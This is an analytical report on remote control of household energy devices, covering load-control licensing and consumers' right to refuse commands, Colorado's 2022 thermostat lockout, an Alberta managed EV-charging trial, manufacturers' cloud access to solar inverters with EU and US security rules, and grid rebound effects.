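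Manufacturers would have to give each appliance a user interface that lets the household overrule outside control. An elderly tenant who can't find the right menu in an app can't use the right to refuse in practice. The quality of the interface matters more for heating than for car charging, because a house gets colder when heating is delayed, while a parked car loses nothing by charging later. Citizens Advice, a charity that advises consumers, told DESNZ that some people need predictable warmth or struggle with complex digital interfaces. It also said that being open about how delays and refusals work is critical to keeping people's trust.

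### Licences for companies that control household load

The appliance rules apply to manufacturers. The companies that send the commands have not needed a licence so far, but separate rules will require one. According to DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), companies can apply for a load control licence from March 2027, and from March 2028 it will be an offence to carry out the licensed activities without one. Both dates depend on Parliament.

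The licence covers two roles, which one company may combine. A load controller creates the command or alters its effect on the appliance. A flexibility service provider holds the contract with the household. DESNZ sorts the messages a load controller might send into three kinds:

| Message | Example | Does creating it count as load control? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Stop charging until midnight | Yes |
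| Constraint | Draw no more than 5 kilowatts between 5 and 7 p.m. | Yes |
| Incentive | Tariff data from which the appliance makes its own schedule | No |

A German network operator's limit or a Californian operating envelope would be a constraint in these terms. DESNZ treats a constraint as control even though the household decides what to do within it.

DESNZ plans to let companies control appliances without a licence if the control benefits only the customer and doesn't serve grid operators or electricity traders. A manufacturer whose cloud service moves a heat pump's consumption into cheaper hours would qualify, although it sends the same kind of instruction as an aggregator. Several respondents to the consultation had warned that manufacturers might otherwise remove smart features to avoid regulation. Because the exemption depends on why a company controls the appliance, it doesn't protect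 against a fault or an intruder in the manufacturer's system.

Licensed providers will have to let customers leave on fair terms, without burdensome steps or an unreasonably long notice period. DESNZ had proposed limiting exit fees to the provider's direct economic loss. One respondent said customers might stay enrolled and keep refusing commands instead of leaving. This would be worse for the grid than if they left, because the provider might keep counting appliances that no longer respond.

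The licence gives weaker protection to the right to refuse a single command. A respondent suggested requiring providers to list this right among the principal terms, which they must explain before a customer signs. DESNZ decided against this, pointing out that the appliance rules already require manufacturers to provide the function and that guidance from Ofgem, the energy regulator, covers the providers. Under that guidance, providers should offer a way to overrule commands and make sure customers know it exists and how to use it. Customers should also be able to rely on it when load control malfunctions or disrupts essential use.

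Ofgem's guidance interprets a binding duty to treat customers fairly, so a provider can't simply ignore it. But a customer comparing contracts is more likely to read a short list of principal terms than to know what the regulator expects. Ofgem also plans to relax some licence conditions for electricity suppliers where their supply licences already protect customers well enough.

All of this assumes that people choose to take part, but DESNZ is considering making participation the default for some of them. Its *Clean Flexibility Roadmap* (2026) commits the government to assessing whether people who receive public support for low-carbon equipment could be put on a flexible tariff unless they opt out. The government wants 10 to 12 gigawatts of household and business flexibility by 2030. It estimates that smart charging can save a driver £330 a year, or about 90 pence a day, so a driver who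 occasionally refuses loses very little.

### Colorado's locked thermostats

In American thermostat programmes, the electricity company raises the temperature setting by a few degrees on a hot afternoon so that the air conditioner runs less until the event ends. Customers who feel too warm can normally turn the setting back down.

Xcel Energy's AC Rewards programme in Colorado gave customers a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year after that. Like the German discount, the annual payment didn't depend on how much control the company used. Xcel had 1.3 million electric customers in the state, according to the television station WPXI.

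On 30 August 2022, temperatures reached the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C) and air conditioners were running hard when a power plant in Pueblo unexpectedly went out of service. Xcel declared an energy emergency and locked the thermostats of 22,000 AC Rewards customers for hours (Denver7, *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*).

Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), with a message citing the emergency. Other customers reported indoor temperatures of up to 88°F (31°C). Locking a thermostat controls only the target temperature, and a poorly insulated house can get much hotter than that.

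Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, said the programme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control in return for the credits. He called the event uncomfortable but "very, very helpful". Talarico said he'd had no idea that Xcel could lock him out, because he had always been able to change the setting when he saw similar messages before. He also thought an emergency meant danger to life, such as a massive wildfire, not a shortage of electricity.

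Denver7 didn't quote the emergency clause, so its report doesn't show how clearly Xcel had explained the lock or defined an emergency. Both men could still be right, one about what customers had agreed to and the other about what they had understood. Romine said this was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not overrule the company. After six summers of events they could refuse, customers had come to expect that choice, and a clause they had accepted years earlier was unlikely to change that expectation. KNSI's *22000 Colorado Xcel Energy Customers Lose Control of Thermostat* (2022) reported that some customers felt dumb for signing up.

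Xcel probably reduced demand only slightly more by refusing to let people opt out. If each locked thermostat cut demand by 1 kilowatt, a reasonable round figure for central air conditioning, the event saved 22 megawatts. If a fifth of the customers had been able to opt out and had done so, the saving would have been 4.4 megawatts smaller. A large generating unit produces several hundred megawatts. Even 4 megawatts can help in a severe shortage, but the publicity from the lockout could make other customers reluctant to enrol.

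Xcel also makes public appeals to save electricity, which reach every customer, not only those in a programme, and which anyone can ignore. When Colorado was short of spare power again on 7 August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked its customers to save electricity from 3 to 10 p.m. Its suggestions included setting thermostats to 78 degrees or higher, about the level at which it had locked Talarico's three years before.

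The British clause on refusal would rule out a lock like Colorado's on a car charger. It would not prevent the harsher measure of cutting off whole neighbourhoods when demand still exceeds supply. Xcel's best defence of the Colorado lock is that a warm house is better than one without power. Customers would have found that easier to accept if they had known about the lock before they needed to use their thermostats.

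### An experiment with car charging in Alberta

Electricity companies tend to worry that a right to refuse makes a programme unreliable. Car charging is the best test of this so far. Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026), a study of a trial in Washington state, describes how managed charging programmes usually work. Software delays charging to save money or relieve the grid but has the car ready when the driver needs it, and the driver can overrule the delay.

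Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, compared this kind of control with time-of-day prices. They worked with FortisAlberta, a network company, and Optiwatt, which makes a charging app. In July 2023 they randomly assigned 202 electric cars, mostly in cities and suburbs near Edmonton and Calgary, to three groups.

Drivers of 70 cars received a reward of 3.5 Canadian cents for each kilowatt-hour they charged at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Drivers of another 70 cars, the managed charging group, received the same reward for all home charging in exchange for letting Optiwatt change the timing. They told the app how full the battery should be and when they planned to leave. They could refuse any delay by pressing a "Charge Now" button, but they then lost that day's reward. Drivers of the remaining 62 cars, the control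 group, received no reward or instructions.

Few streets have enough electric cars to overload a transformer, so the researchers put the cars into groups of ten, each sharing a "virtual transformer". Every day they gave each transformer a random capacity between 12 and 24 kilowatts and subtracted what ten ordinary homes typically use at each hour. This usually left room for one to three cars to charge at once. The app staggered the managed cars' charging to stay within the limit, and the researchers recorded how far each group exceeded it.

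The time-of-day reward cut charging at peak times by almost half and raised it by 54 percent in the cheap hours. Overloads fell by 70 percent at peak times but rose by 133 percent in the cheap hours, because the cars then charged at the same time. The biggest surge came just after 10 p.m. Managed charging reduced peak overloads by 66 percent without causing a new surge later.

A formula that Bailey and colleagues take from earlier work on network planning explains the difference. The capacity a transformer needs is

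q = Σ (m + λ × K × s)

where the sum runs over the homes it supplies, m is a home's average demand at peak times, s is how much that demand varies, K is how closely the variations coincide with the neighbours', and λ is the planner's safety margin. A car charger increases s because it draws so much power. A cheap period that starts at the same moment for everyone also increases K.

Suppose ten homes each have an average demand of 1.5 kilowatts with a variation of 3, and the planner uses a margin of 2. With K at 0.2, they need 10 × (1.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 3) = 27 kilowatts. With K at 0.4, they need 39, although no home uses more electricity over the day. In the experiment, peak transformer demand averaged 24 percent above the control group's with time-of-day prices and 17 percent below it with managed charging.

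Managed charging achieved this even though drivers could refuse it. They pressed "Charge Now" in only 44 of 5,743 managed sessions at home, or 0.8 percent. Refusing cost them little, since a typical day's charging earned them about 76 cents. The more likely reason they rarely refused is that managed charging caused them so little inconvenience. A driver who plugs in at 6 p.m. and leaves at 7 the next morning seldom cares when the car charges in between. Drivers might have refused far more often if the software had sometimes left them with a half-empty battery.

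Less encouragingly, 20 of the 70 managed cars dropped out before the end, compared with nine of the 70 with time-of-day rewards and three in the control group. Nine of the 20 left because Tesla's system blocked the app's repeated attempts to log in and the drivers never completed the password resets needed to reconnect. Without those nine, the difference in dropouts between managed charging and time-of-day rewards is not statistically significant. But the researchers acknowledge that satisfied drivers might have made the effort to reconnect. They therefore repeated the analysis, assuming that every car that left behaved like one in the control group. The reduction in peak overloads became about 14 percent smaller, and the advantage over time-of-day prices in the cheap hours hardly changed.

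Drivers had not specifically chosen managed charging, so the researchers also asked the control group whether they would join such a programme. Of the 35 who answered, 34 (97 percent) accepted, and payments of $0, $75 or $150 made no clear difference. After six months, 28 of the 34 (82 percent) were still enrolled, the same share as among the original managed cars if password failures are excluded. All 35 had already volunteered for a charging trial, so the result doesn't show how many drivers in general would agree.

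*Show Me the Money!* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment in Calgary, found that payments strongly shifted when drivers charged their cars, while appeals without payment had no measurable effect. Once the payments stopped, drivers went back to their old hours. A grid company that relies on willing customers instead of a bigger transformer will therefore probably have to keep paying them. The result also gives some reason to doubt that public appeals work, although a request to help prevent a blackout may move people more than a routine message about charging.

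### Whether an operator can count on people who may refuse

If ten cars share a transformer and all charge every night, and each driver independently refuses 0.8 percent of the time, as in Alberta, at least one will refuse about one night in fourteen, and two or more about one night in 400. Transformers can carry well above their rated power for short periods, so one extra car is usually tolerable. For ordinary car charging, the risk to the neighbours looks small enough to cover with a modest reserve.

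Larger groups are more predictable still, as long as people decide independently. If each of N customers refuses with probability p, the number who refuse typically varies by

√(N × p × (1 − p))

around its average. With 22,000 thermostats and a refusal rate of 20 percent, an operator would expect 4,400 refusals, give or take about 60. It could simply enrol a quarter more customers than it needs.

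People don't decide independently on the days that matter most. A heatwave makes every house uncomfortable at the same time, and a forecast snowstorm might make a whole town want full batteries by evening. If the refusal rate on the hottest day of the year is 40 percent instead of 20, only 13,200 of the 22,000 thermostats respond instead of 17,600. An average from mild days wouldn't reveal this in advance. The Alberta experiment can't rule it out either, because its cars were scattered across the region and drivers were never asked to go without something they needed.

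Even so, taking away the right to refuse may be a poor way to make a scheme dependable. In Australia's more mature emergency schemes, only about half to two thirds of solar systems respond to a command, although their owners have no right to refuse it. Where owners can refuse, the share of devices that respond is

a × (1 − p)

where a is the share that work properly and p the share whose owners refuse. If 60 percent work and 10 percent of owners refuse, the operator gets 54 percent. Abolishing refusal raises this to 60. Getting 90 percent of the devices to work while owners keep their right raises it to 81.

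Enrolment is a bigger limit than either of these. The 22,000 customers Xcel locked out were fewer than 2 percent of its electric customers in Colorado. Detroit Edison's old water heater programme, by contrast, had signed up almost everyone who was eligible. For Xcel, persuading another 2 percent of customers to join would have been worth several times more than stopping a fifth of existing members from opting out.

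Car-charging schemes can therefore let drivers refuse and still be dependable, since drivers set the deadline and seldom notice the delay. An operator would need to measure refusals on the worst days before assuming the same of air conditioning in a heatwave. If it needs part of the response to be certain, it can offer a separate contract that pays customers more to give up the right to refuse in an emergency. Those customers would know what they had agreed to, and the rest could still turn their thermostats down.

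## Manufacturers' remote access to the devices they sold

Manufacturers can usually replace their car chargers' software over the internet, including the option that lets a British driver overrule a company that delays charging. The same is true of most solar inverters, home batteries and heat pumps with an online connection. A German network operator needs a statute, a measured overload and a control box before it can limit a charger to 4.2 kilowatts, while the manufacturer can set the same limit through the connection it already keeps for the phone app.

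### How the connection works

An online inverter opens an encrypted connection to the manufacturer's server, usually over the home's Wi-Fi. The router allows the connection because it starts from inside the home, as a web browser's does, and the server can then send messages back. The inverter uploads readings every few minutes. When the owner changes a battery setting in the app, the request normally goes from the phone to the manufacturer's cloud and then to the battery, even if the owner is standing next to the battery.

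Installers and the manufacturer's service staff use the same route with wider permissions. They can typically change the maximum output, the battery's schedule and the voltage at which the inverter cuts out, but only within the limits set by the program on the device. A firmware update replaces that program, so it can change any limit set in software, as well as how the inverter responds to a network operator's command. Inverters should check a digital signature before they install an update. This check stops outsiders from installing their own firmware, but it doesn't restrict the manufacturer, which holds the signing key.

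Remote access by manufacturers is normal in the industry. In most solar installations, the supplier's cloud handles monitoring and maintenance, according to the German broadcaster DW. One Chinese platform, Solarman PV, advertised that it monitored 195 gigawatts in 190 countries, nearly a tenth of the world's solar capacity. Monitoring doesn't always include control, so Solarman may be able to switch off much less than that. *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears* quotes Christoph Podewils, head of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, as saying that every inverter manufacturer has internet access to its products, for instance to update firmware. The council's members compete with Chinese companies, but his statement covers those members too.

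The manufacturer's authority usually comes from terms of use that the owner accepts when setting up the app. These terms seldom resemble the German or even the South Australian rules, and they rarely name a trigger, a maximum duration or a minimum level of power that the owner keeps.

### Public commands on private servers

Aggregators and utilities often use the manufacturer's remote access because they then don't have to install anything in the home. The manufacturer offers an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that other companies' software may send to its cloud. The owner logs in once and authorizes an aggregator. The aggregator's server can then send a request to charge the owner's battery at 3 kilowatts from 2 p.m., for example, to the manufacturer's server, which passes the instruction to the battery.

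Some public schemes also depend on manufacturers' servers. Many of South Australia's appointed agents reach inverters through manufacturers' platforms, and in the Viflex pilot, German transmission companies reached heat pumps through Viessmann's platform. A system operator's order under national rules can therefore pass through a private company's computers, possibly in another country.

A manufacturer can change its API, charge for it or close it. The Alberta charging experiment lost some of its cars when Tesla's system blocked the app's logins, even though the app company had the drivers' consent. A manufacturer that sells its own aggregation service also has a commercial reason to give rivals slower or narrower access.

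Grid companies can bypass the manufacturer's cloud by sending commands through the smart meter, as they do in Germany. But the device still runs the manufacturer's firmware. A faulty or malicious update could make it ignore the grid company's limit, and the company might notice only when its measurements did not change.

### The Deye inverters that stopped working

In November 2024, some homeowners in the United States found that their inverters, made by the Chinese company Deye, had stopped working. Messages on the inverters' screens referred to exclusivity agreements. On 19 November, Deye's competitor EG4 Electronics (2024) and its partner Luxpowertek issued a statement about reports of "unauthorized" shutdowns among people who live off the grid, whose homes can lose all mains-voltage power when an inverter stops.

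The agreements were between companies. Deye makes inverters that the American company Sol-Ark sells under its own name. According to *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, on the technology blog BornCity, Sol-Ark has had the exclusive right to sell them in the United States since 2018, and other companies violated that right by selling Deye-branded units there. The blog took this from another website, which probably drew on court documents.

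Deye gave a different contractual reason to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, saying its contracts forbid distributors to sell products in the United States that lack certification to the American UL safety standards and aren't listed by local utilities. Either reason might justify action against a distributor, but wouldn't show that the homeowner had agreed to let anyone stop the inverter.

Deye also denied having done so, telling heise online that it had not remotely controlled or affected any device and that only "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed a pop-up message. BornCity, however, reported cases in Britain and Pakistan. There seems to be no reliable count of the inverters that stopped, and no public technical analysis of why they did.

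A preset lock could possibly reconcile some of these accounts. If the firmware checked which country an inverter was running in and stopped it in the wrong one, the inverter could shut down without anyone at Deye sending a command that day. Whoever put the lock in the software would still be responsible, because the owner would have bought a device with an undisclosed override.

Deye's later *General Warranty Agreement* (2025) excludes hybrid inverters sold and installed in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico and Mexico from warranty support. This is an ordinary way to protect a sales territory, and it leaves the owner with a working inverter, whereas a remote lock deprives the owner of it because of a dispute between the manufacturer and its distributors.

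### How much power a few companies can reach

Millions of inverters stopping at once could endanger the whole grid. System operators in continental Europe hold reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. A bigger loss can lower the grid's frequency so far that automatic equipment starts to disconnect customers.

A few manufacturers have sold far more capacity than that. A member of the European Parliament put Huawei's inverters in Europe at over 115 gigawatts, and those of six Chinese suppliers together at over 219 gigawatts, in a written question to the European Commission, *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid*. These figures are not an official finding, but Abnett and colleagues also put Chinese-made capacity in Europe's grid at more than 200 gigawatts.

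Suppose Huawei's inverters are producing half their rated power on a sunny day. The share that would have to stop at once to use up the whole reserve is

3 / (115 × 0.5) ≈ 5 percent

The other five suppliers average about 21 gigawatts each, so at the same output roughly 30 percent of an average supplier's inverters would be enough. This calculation is limited because not every inverter is online, solar panels produce nothing at night, and a gradual loss would give operators time to respond. Even so, a manufacturer, or someone who had taken over its cloud, wouldn't need to reach every device.

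The parliamentary question makes the danger look greater by citing the collapse of Spain's grid in April 2025 after a loss of 2.2 gigawatts. In that blackout, rising voltage made power stations disconnect one after another, so the size of the first losses is a poor guide to what a healthy grid can withstand. However, remote access isn't limited to switching devices off. Martin (2026), in *Foreign Inverter Ban*, quotes an American government task force that also worried about inverters adding power to the grid and disrupting the local voltage.

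Manufacturers of any nationality can control many solar installations at once through their cloud services. PV Tech, a trade magazine, names the German company SMA and SolarEdge, which is based in Israel, among those with control over very large numbers of home inverters. An expert interviewed by DW thought it would be "tricky" for an attacker to coordinate access to enough installations at once, which is a real obstacle for someone who has to break into them one at a time.

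### The reports of undocumented parts

In May 2025, news reports cited two unnamed people who said that some Chinese inverters contained communication parts missing from the product documents. According to The Watch, they said the parts provided extra channels that could bypass firewalls. If so, a solar park that had blocked the manufacturer's official connection might still be reachable.

The two people said they lacked permission to speak to the press, which is a plausible reason for staying anonymous, but their anonymity makes it hard for outsiders to check what they found. Nobody seems to have named the inverter models concerned or published a test that others could repeat. An undocumented part may be a deliberate back door, or a radio module that the factory fits to every version of a circuit board and leaves unused in some. To tell which, an examiner would have to check whether the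 part was powered, could reach an outside network and could change how the inverter behaved.

The reports nevertheless influenced policy. The European parliamentary question cites them, and the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative members of the US Congress, says one of them prompted its call for action. But for most homes the hidden parts, if they exist, add little to the risk, because a household has no firewall designed to keep the manufacturer out. The app needs the manufacturer's cloud to work.

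### Lithuania and the European Union

Lithuania has moved to block Chinese suppliers' remote access to control systems, according to Abnett and colleagues. This is cheaper than banning the equipment, because a solar park can keep its inverters and have a trusted company operate them.

The restriction applies only above 100 kilowatts, which leaves out homes. PV Tech attributes the threshold to the government's wish not to annoy climate-conscious voters in 2024, an election year. The threshold also has a technical reason. A solar park's operator can put a control computer between the inverters and the internet, whereas a home inverter is a single box that connects directly to the manufacturer. Sadot, an expert quoted by PV Tech, called protecting homes and small businesses "a very hard technical problem".

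A threshold like Lithuania's would matter more in a bigger country. Solar systems of 10 kilowatts each on 300,000 homes would reach 3 gigawatts, and Germany has many times that number of systems.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important organizations, requires energy companies to manage risks from their suppliers. It also lets the Commission coordinate risk assessments of critical supply chains. A household with solar panels isn't an energy company under the directive, so no one has to assess the supplier risks of its inverter.

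The Cyber Resilience Act covers the products themselves. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents. From December 2027 the Act will also require products to meet basic security standards and manufacturers to supply security updates.

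These duties should make it harder for outsiders to break in and for companies to hide break-ins. They do little about a manufacturer that deliberately uses its own access. A company locking its inverters to enforce a sales contract probably doesn't count as an "exploited vulnerability". The duty to supply updates gives manufacturers another reason to keep their remote connection to the devices.

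In the EU's strongest measure so far, the Commission in spring 2026 barred EU funds from projects that use inverters from suppliers linked to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats* (Pacheco, 2026) reports that the ban includes loans from the European Investment Bank. *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS* (ESS News, 2026) adds that the ban covers the equivalent equipment in battery storage, as well as companies that the listed countries own or control, wherever they operate. Projects at an advanced stage could apply for an exemption if they were ready for a decision by 1 November. The Commission refused to postpone that date, according to *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (Euronews, 2026).

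The ban on EU funding for these inverters affects some households, because 70 percent of home solar installations in Latvia and Estonia receive some form of EU support. Abnett and colleagues estimate that the ban covers at least 14 gigawatts of new solar capacity a year, more than a fifth of what the EU installs. But member states can still buy the inverters with their own money, as DW points out, and those already in use can stay.

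The Commission based the decision partly on classified evidence. The industry association SolarPower Europe complained that the Commission had published no written justification for the decision or definition of its scope, according to PV Tech's *SolarPower Europe*. This secrecy prevents manufacturers from answering the case against them and owners from judging whether their inverters are a risk, though it may be unavoidable when the evidence comes from intelligence services.

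The EU is negotiating a wider law, a revision of its Cybersecurity Act that the Commission proposed in January 2026. It could force companies in critical sectors to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers, even if they bought it lawfully. By May, several member states doubted that the EU had the legal power to do this, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). In October, an expert group advising the Commission wanted to go further and restrict high-risk components and software in every part of the solar market, including plug-in systems (*EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers*, 2026).

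The member states, however, have since dropped a provision that would have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, according to a 3 December report by Kitson (2026), *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*. Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, could still face limits in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026). Judging suppliers one by one is fairer to companies with good security, but it takes longer, and a supplier can reorganize under another name.

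### American rules

On 28 July 2026 the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models therefore can't get the authorization that most electronic devices need before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. The government's security assessment warned that remote connections could let foreign firms turn inverters off, but the notice doesn't cite a case in which a foreign firm had used this ability against the grid.

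On 20 August the FCC narrowed the entry to inverters that can both work in parallel with the public grid and communicate remotely, by cable or wirelessly. The Department of War had decided that inverters that cannot connect to the grid posed only local risks. This makes sense for protecting the grid, but a family living off the grid, like some of those in the Deye reports, could still lose power.

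An inverter generally counts as domestic rather than "foreign-produced" if it is assembled in the United States and American components make up more than 65 percent of the component cost. German and Japanese products can fail this test as well as Chinese ones, and so can those of American brands that manufacture abroad. Companies can apply for an exemption, but *It Happened* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stoel Rives, found that the application centres on plans to manufacture in the United States. The application includes no code audit and no way to show that outsiders can't manipulate the device.

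The rule therefore works partly as industrial policy. It may reduce foreign governments' influence over new inverters, but an inverter from Texas can have the same cloud connection and unrestricted updates as one from Shenzhen.

The White House's executive order of 26 August, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), covers software, maintenance services and remote access for large grid equipment, as well as the hardware. It also lets the energy secretary, after considering the effect on reliability, make owners isolate, disconnect or replace equipment they have already installed. The order excludes local distribution, so it appears not to cover rooftop inverters. Implementing rules are due by 24 December 2026.

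| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on a home inverter already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania's access rule | Remote access by Chinese suppliers, above 100 kW | None |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Insecure products and unreported vulnerabilities | Manufacturer must report exploited flaws |
| EU funding ban | EU money for inverters from high-risk suppliers | None |
| FCC Covered List | Sale of new foreign-produced models | Keeps running, and may receive software updates |
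| US executive order | Risky equipment in the bulk-power system | Apparently none |

None of these measures takes away a manufacturer's access to a home inverter that is already on the wall.

### Updates, maintenance and the cost of replacement

Manufacturers have good reason to keep some access. A device that stays on a roof for ten years will need security fixes, and sending a technician to every house would be slow and expensive. If grid rules change, an update can adjust the voltage settings of a million inverters in days. Installers can also use remote diagnosis to find out which part to bring.

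American regulators accepted the point about updates. Putting inverters on the Covered List would have blocked most software changes to models already in use, so the FCC waived that restriction the same day. The waiver runs until at least 1 January 2029 and covers updates that fix vulnerabilities or keep the product working. The government's position is awkward but defensible. It considers foreign access to inverters dangerous but lets it continue because unrepaired inverters might be more dangerous.

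But a need for updates doesn't justify unlimited access. Manufacturers could separate permissions so that a service employee who can read an inverter's data can't also stop it. They could send updates to small groups of devices first, and have an independent body approve any that affect how devices behave on the grid. A physical switch could let owners block remote commands while the device continues to send readings. These measures wouldn't stop a determined manufacturer, because it writes the code, but they would slow down a mass shutdown and make it easier to detect.

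*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, a report by the consultancy DNV for SolarPower Europe, proposes a geographical limit modelled on EU data protection law. Companies could control large groups of small solar systems only from regions with security equivalent to the EU's. High-risk companies would have to develop technical safeguards, which authorities would approve and monitor. The proposal would keep existing inverters useful, which suits SolarPower Europe, whose members install them. But moving a server to the EU doesn't change who writes the updates, so the rule would also have to cover the key that signs them and the staff who can use it.

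Chinese companies reject the suspicion. Sungrow, one of the largest, says it strictly follows EU rules and builds cybersecurity into its products. The Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels told Pacheco that treating ordinary commercial technology as a geopolitical threat could harm competition and supply chains. A good record is relevant evidence, but it doesn't prove how a company would respond if its government ordered it to act in a crisis.

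Buying other inverters adds little to the cost of a new project. European inverters cost 20 to 40 percent more, according to Abnett and colleagues, but the inverter is a small part of the total, so the whole system costs about 2 percent more. ESMC's *Proposed amendments to the CSA2* gives the same figure for large projects and about 4 percent for homes. On a €15,000 home system, that is about €600. ESMC's members would gain from a ban, but the Commission's estimate for large projects is also below 2 percent.

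Forecasts of how much the ban will reduce construction vary widely. The head of the Czech Solar Association, which opposes the ban and counts Huawei among its members, expects installations to fall by at least two thirds over the next few years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects a 3 percent reduction in solar and storage across the EU from 2027 to 2030, according to *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026). The smaller reduction is more consistent with the small increase in cost, but installations could fall further in countries where Chinese companies provide most of the local support.

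Replacing 200 gigawatts of inverters that are already installed would cost €10 billion before labour, assuming a low round figure of €50 per kilowatt. Home inverters cost more per kilowatt, and many owners would have to pay for a risk they didn't create. PV Tech doubts that any politician would want to tell 100,000 people to replace a working inverter or battery.

Waiting for the devices to wear out would be cheaper. ESMC says an inverter lasts 8 to 12 years, so if Europe stopped connecting new ones from high-risk suppliers, roughly a tenth of the old ones would wear out each year. Huawei's 115 gigawatts of inverter capacity would shrink by about 11.5 gigawatts a year. At half output, its remaining inverters would still produce more than the 3-gigawatt reserve for over nine years.

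## How commands to many devices at once go wrong

Many devices reacting at the same time can endanger the grid even if nobody misuses their control over them. This can happen when electricity gets cheaper everywhere at midnight, when a server comes back online, or when every manufacturer has taken the same setting from a technical standard. The resulting change in power can be as large as one caused by a deliberate command.

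### Thousands of devices start in the same second

If 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts start together, demand jumps by

100,000 × 7 kW = 700 megawatts

This affects the grid in the same way as losing a power station of that size. The frequency falls until reserves fill the gap. If each charger first waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, about 167 of them start every second, and demand rises by only

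700 MW / 10 minutes = 70 megawatts a minute

The chargers still eventually reach 700 megawatts, but system operators handle rises that fast on ordinary mornings, when people get up.

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* make this delay compulsory in Britain. A charger must wait a new random time of up to 600 seconds whenever it is about to start charging or change speed. The average wait is five minutes, which makes no difference to a car parked at home all night. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, which would slow the same rise to about 23 megawatts a minute.

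The random delay doesn't apply while a company controls the charger directly to provide a service to the grid. Such a service may have to cut charging within seconds of a power station failing, so a random delay would defeat its purpose. The company therefore has to stagger its own commands when speed isn't needed.

A jump of 700 megawatts in demand wouldn't bring down Britain's grid by itself. Bell (2026) reports in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, a study for Ofgem, that the grid's security standard allows for sudden supply losses of 1,320 megawatts in normal cases and 1,800 in infrequent ones. NESO, Britain's system operator, has set a maximum frequency change of 0.5 hertz for the smaller loss. About 190,000 chargers starting together would add as much demand as the smaller loss takes away in supply, and about 257,000 would equal the larger one. Britain has well over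 a million electric cars. The reserve held for such losses would also have to cover any power station that failed in the same minute.

According to Bell, grid frequency records already show the effect of devices switching together when smart tariffs change, though the effect is still too small to require much extra reserve. He recommended that the industry investigate the risk and consider small random delays.

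The delay is compulsory only for chargers sold since June 2022, and DESNZ found a loophole in the rule. The regulations let the owner cancel the delay, and some companies took this to mean that the owner could turn it off for good. The UK government's draft appliance rules would let owners cancel it for only one session at a time, and would extend the delay to home batteries and heating. BEAMA, which represents manufacturers, wants the government to keep these delays to a minimum.

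The draft would still exempt appliances that a company controls directly and let that company adjust the delay remotely. A careless command could therefore start a very large number of appliances at once. DESNZ intends to guard against this through conditions in the load control licence.

Delays of up to ten minutes do little to spread the load on a single street. If ten cars on one transformer each charge for an hour, all ten will be charging from the tenth minute on, so the delays need to span hours.

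Prices that everyone sees at the same time can overload the local grid. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, Hirth (2026) reviewed 44 studies of electric cars that charge according to price, and almost all found a new local peak in demand during the cheap hours. He argues that most of the studies exaggerate this peak, because 34 of the 38 simulations among them kept the price fixed no matter how many cars charged. In reality, a national fleet charging in the cheapest hour raises the price of that hour, so some cars can charge more cheaply in another.

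Hirth simulated 100 German households on one transformer, half of them with a car that charged at 11 kilowatts when power was cheapest. The households' peak demand rose from 143 kilowatts to well over 500 with fixed prices, but to less than 180 when prices reacted to demand. Adjusted for the extra electricity the cars used, the increases were 260 percent and 5 percent.

This encouraging result depends on electricity retailers correctly predicting how their customers will respond, and Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that they don't yet. The peak also returns in neighbourhoods with many more electric cars than the national average, because a national price doesn't change with the load on a single street. And since the model uses hourly steps, it doesn't cover the jump in the first seconds of an hour, which the random delay prevents.

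### Held-back devices all need power afterwards

Heat pumps and water heaters normally run only part of the time, and they run at different moments in different homes. Suppose 1,000 heat pumps draw 3 kilowatts each while running, and each runs a third of the time. Together they draw about 1 megawatt. After two hours without power, nearly every home is below its target temperature. When the operator lifts the restriction, all 1,000 start and draw 3 megawatts. If devices normally run for a fraction d of the time, this rebound can reach

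1 / d

times their usual demand. It lasts until the homes have caught up. The Wisconsin water heaters that drew three times the load the utility had shed fit this pattern.

Demand from car chargers rebounds after a block because cars that would have charged at different times all start together. Suppose 40 cars come home at a steady rate between 5 and 9 p.m., and each needs an hour at 11 kilowatts. Normally, about ten charge at any one time, drawing 110 kilowatts. If the operator blocks charging until 9, all 40 start then and draw 440 kilowatts.

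A milder restriction reduces the rebound but doesn't prevent it. If the operator limits each charger to 4.2 kilowatts, a car takes about 2.6 hours to charge, so 26 cars are still charging at 9 p.m. Lifting the limit then raises their demand from about 110 kilowatts to 286 kilowatts. Germany's rules therefore require operators to restore power in steps.

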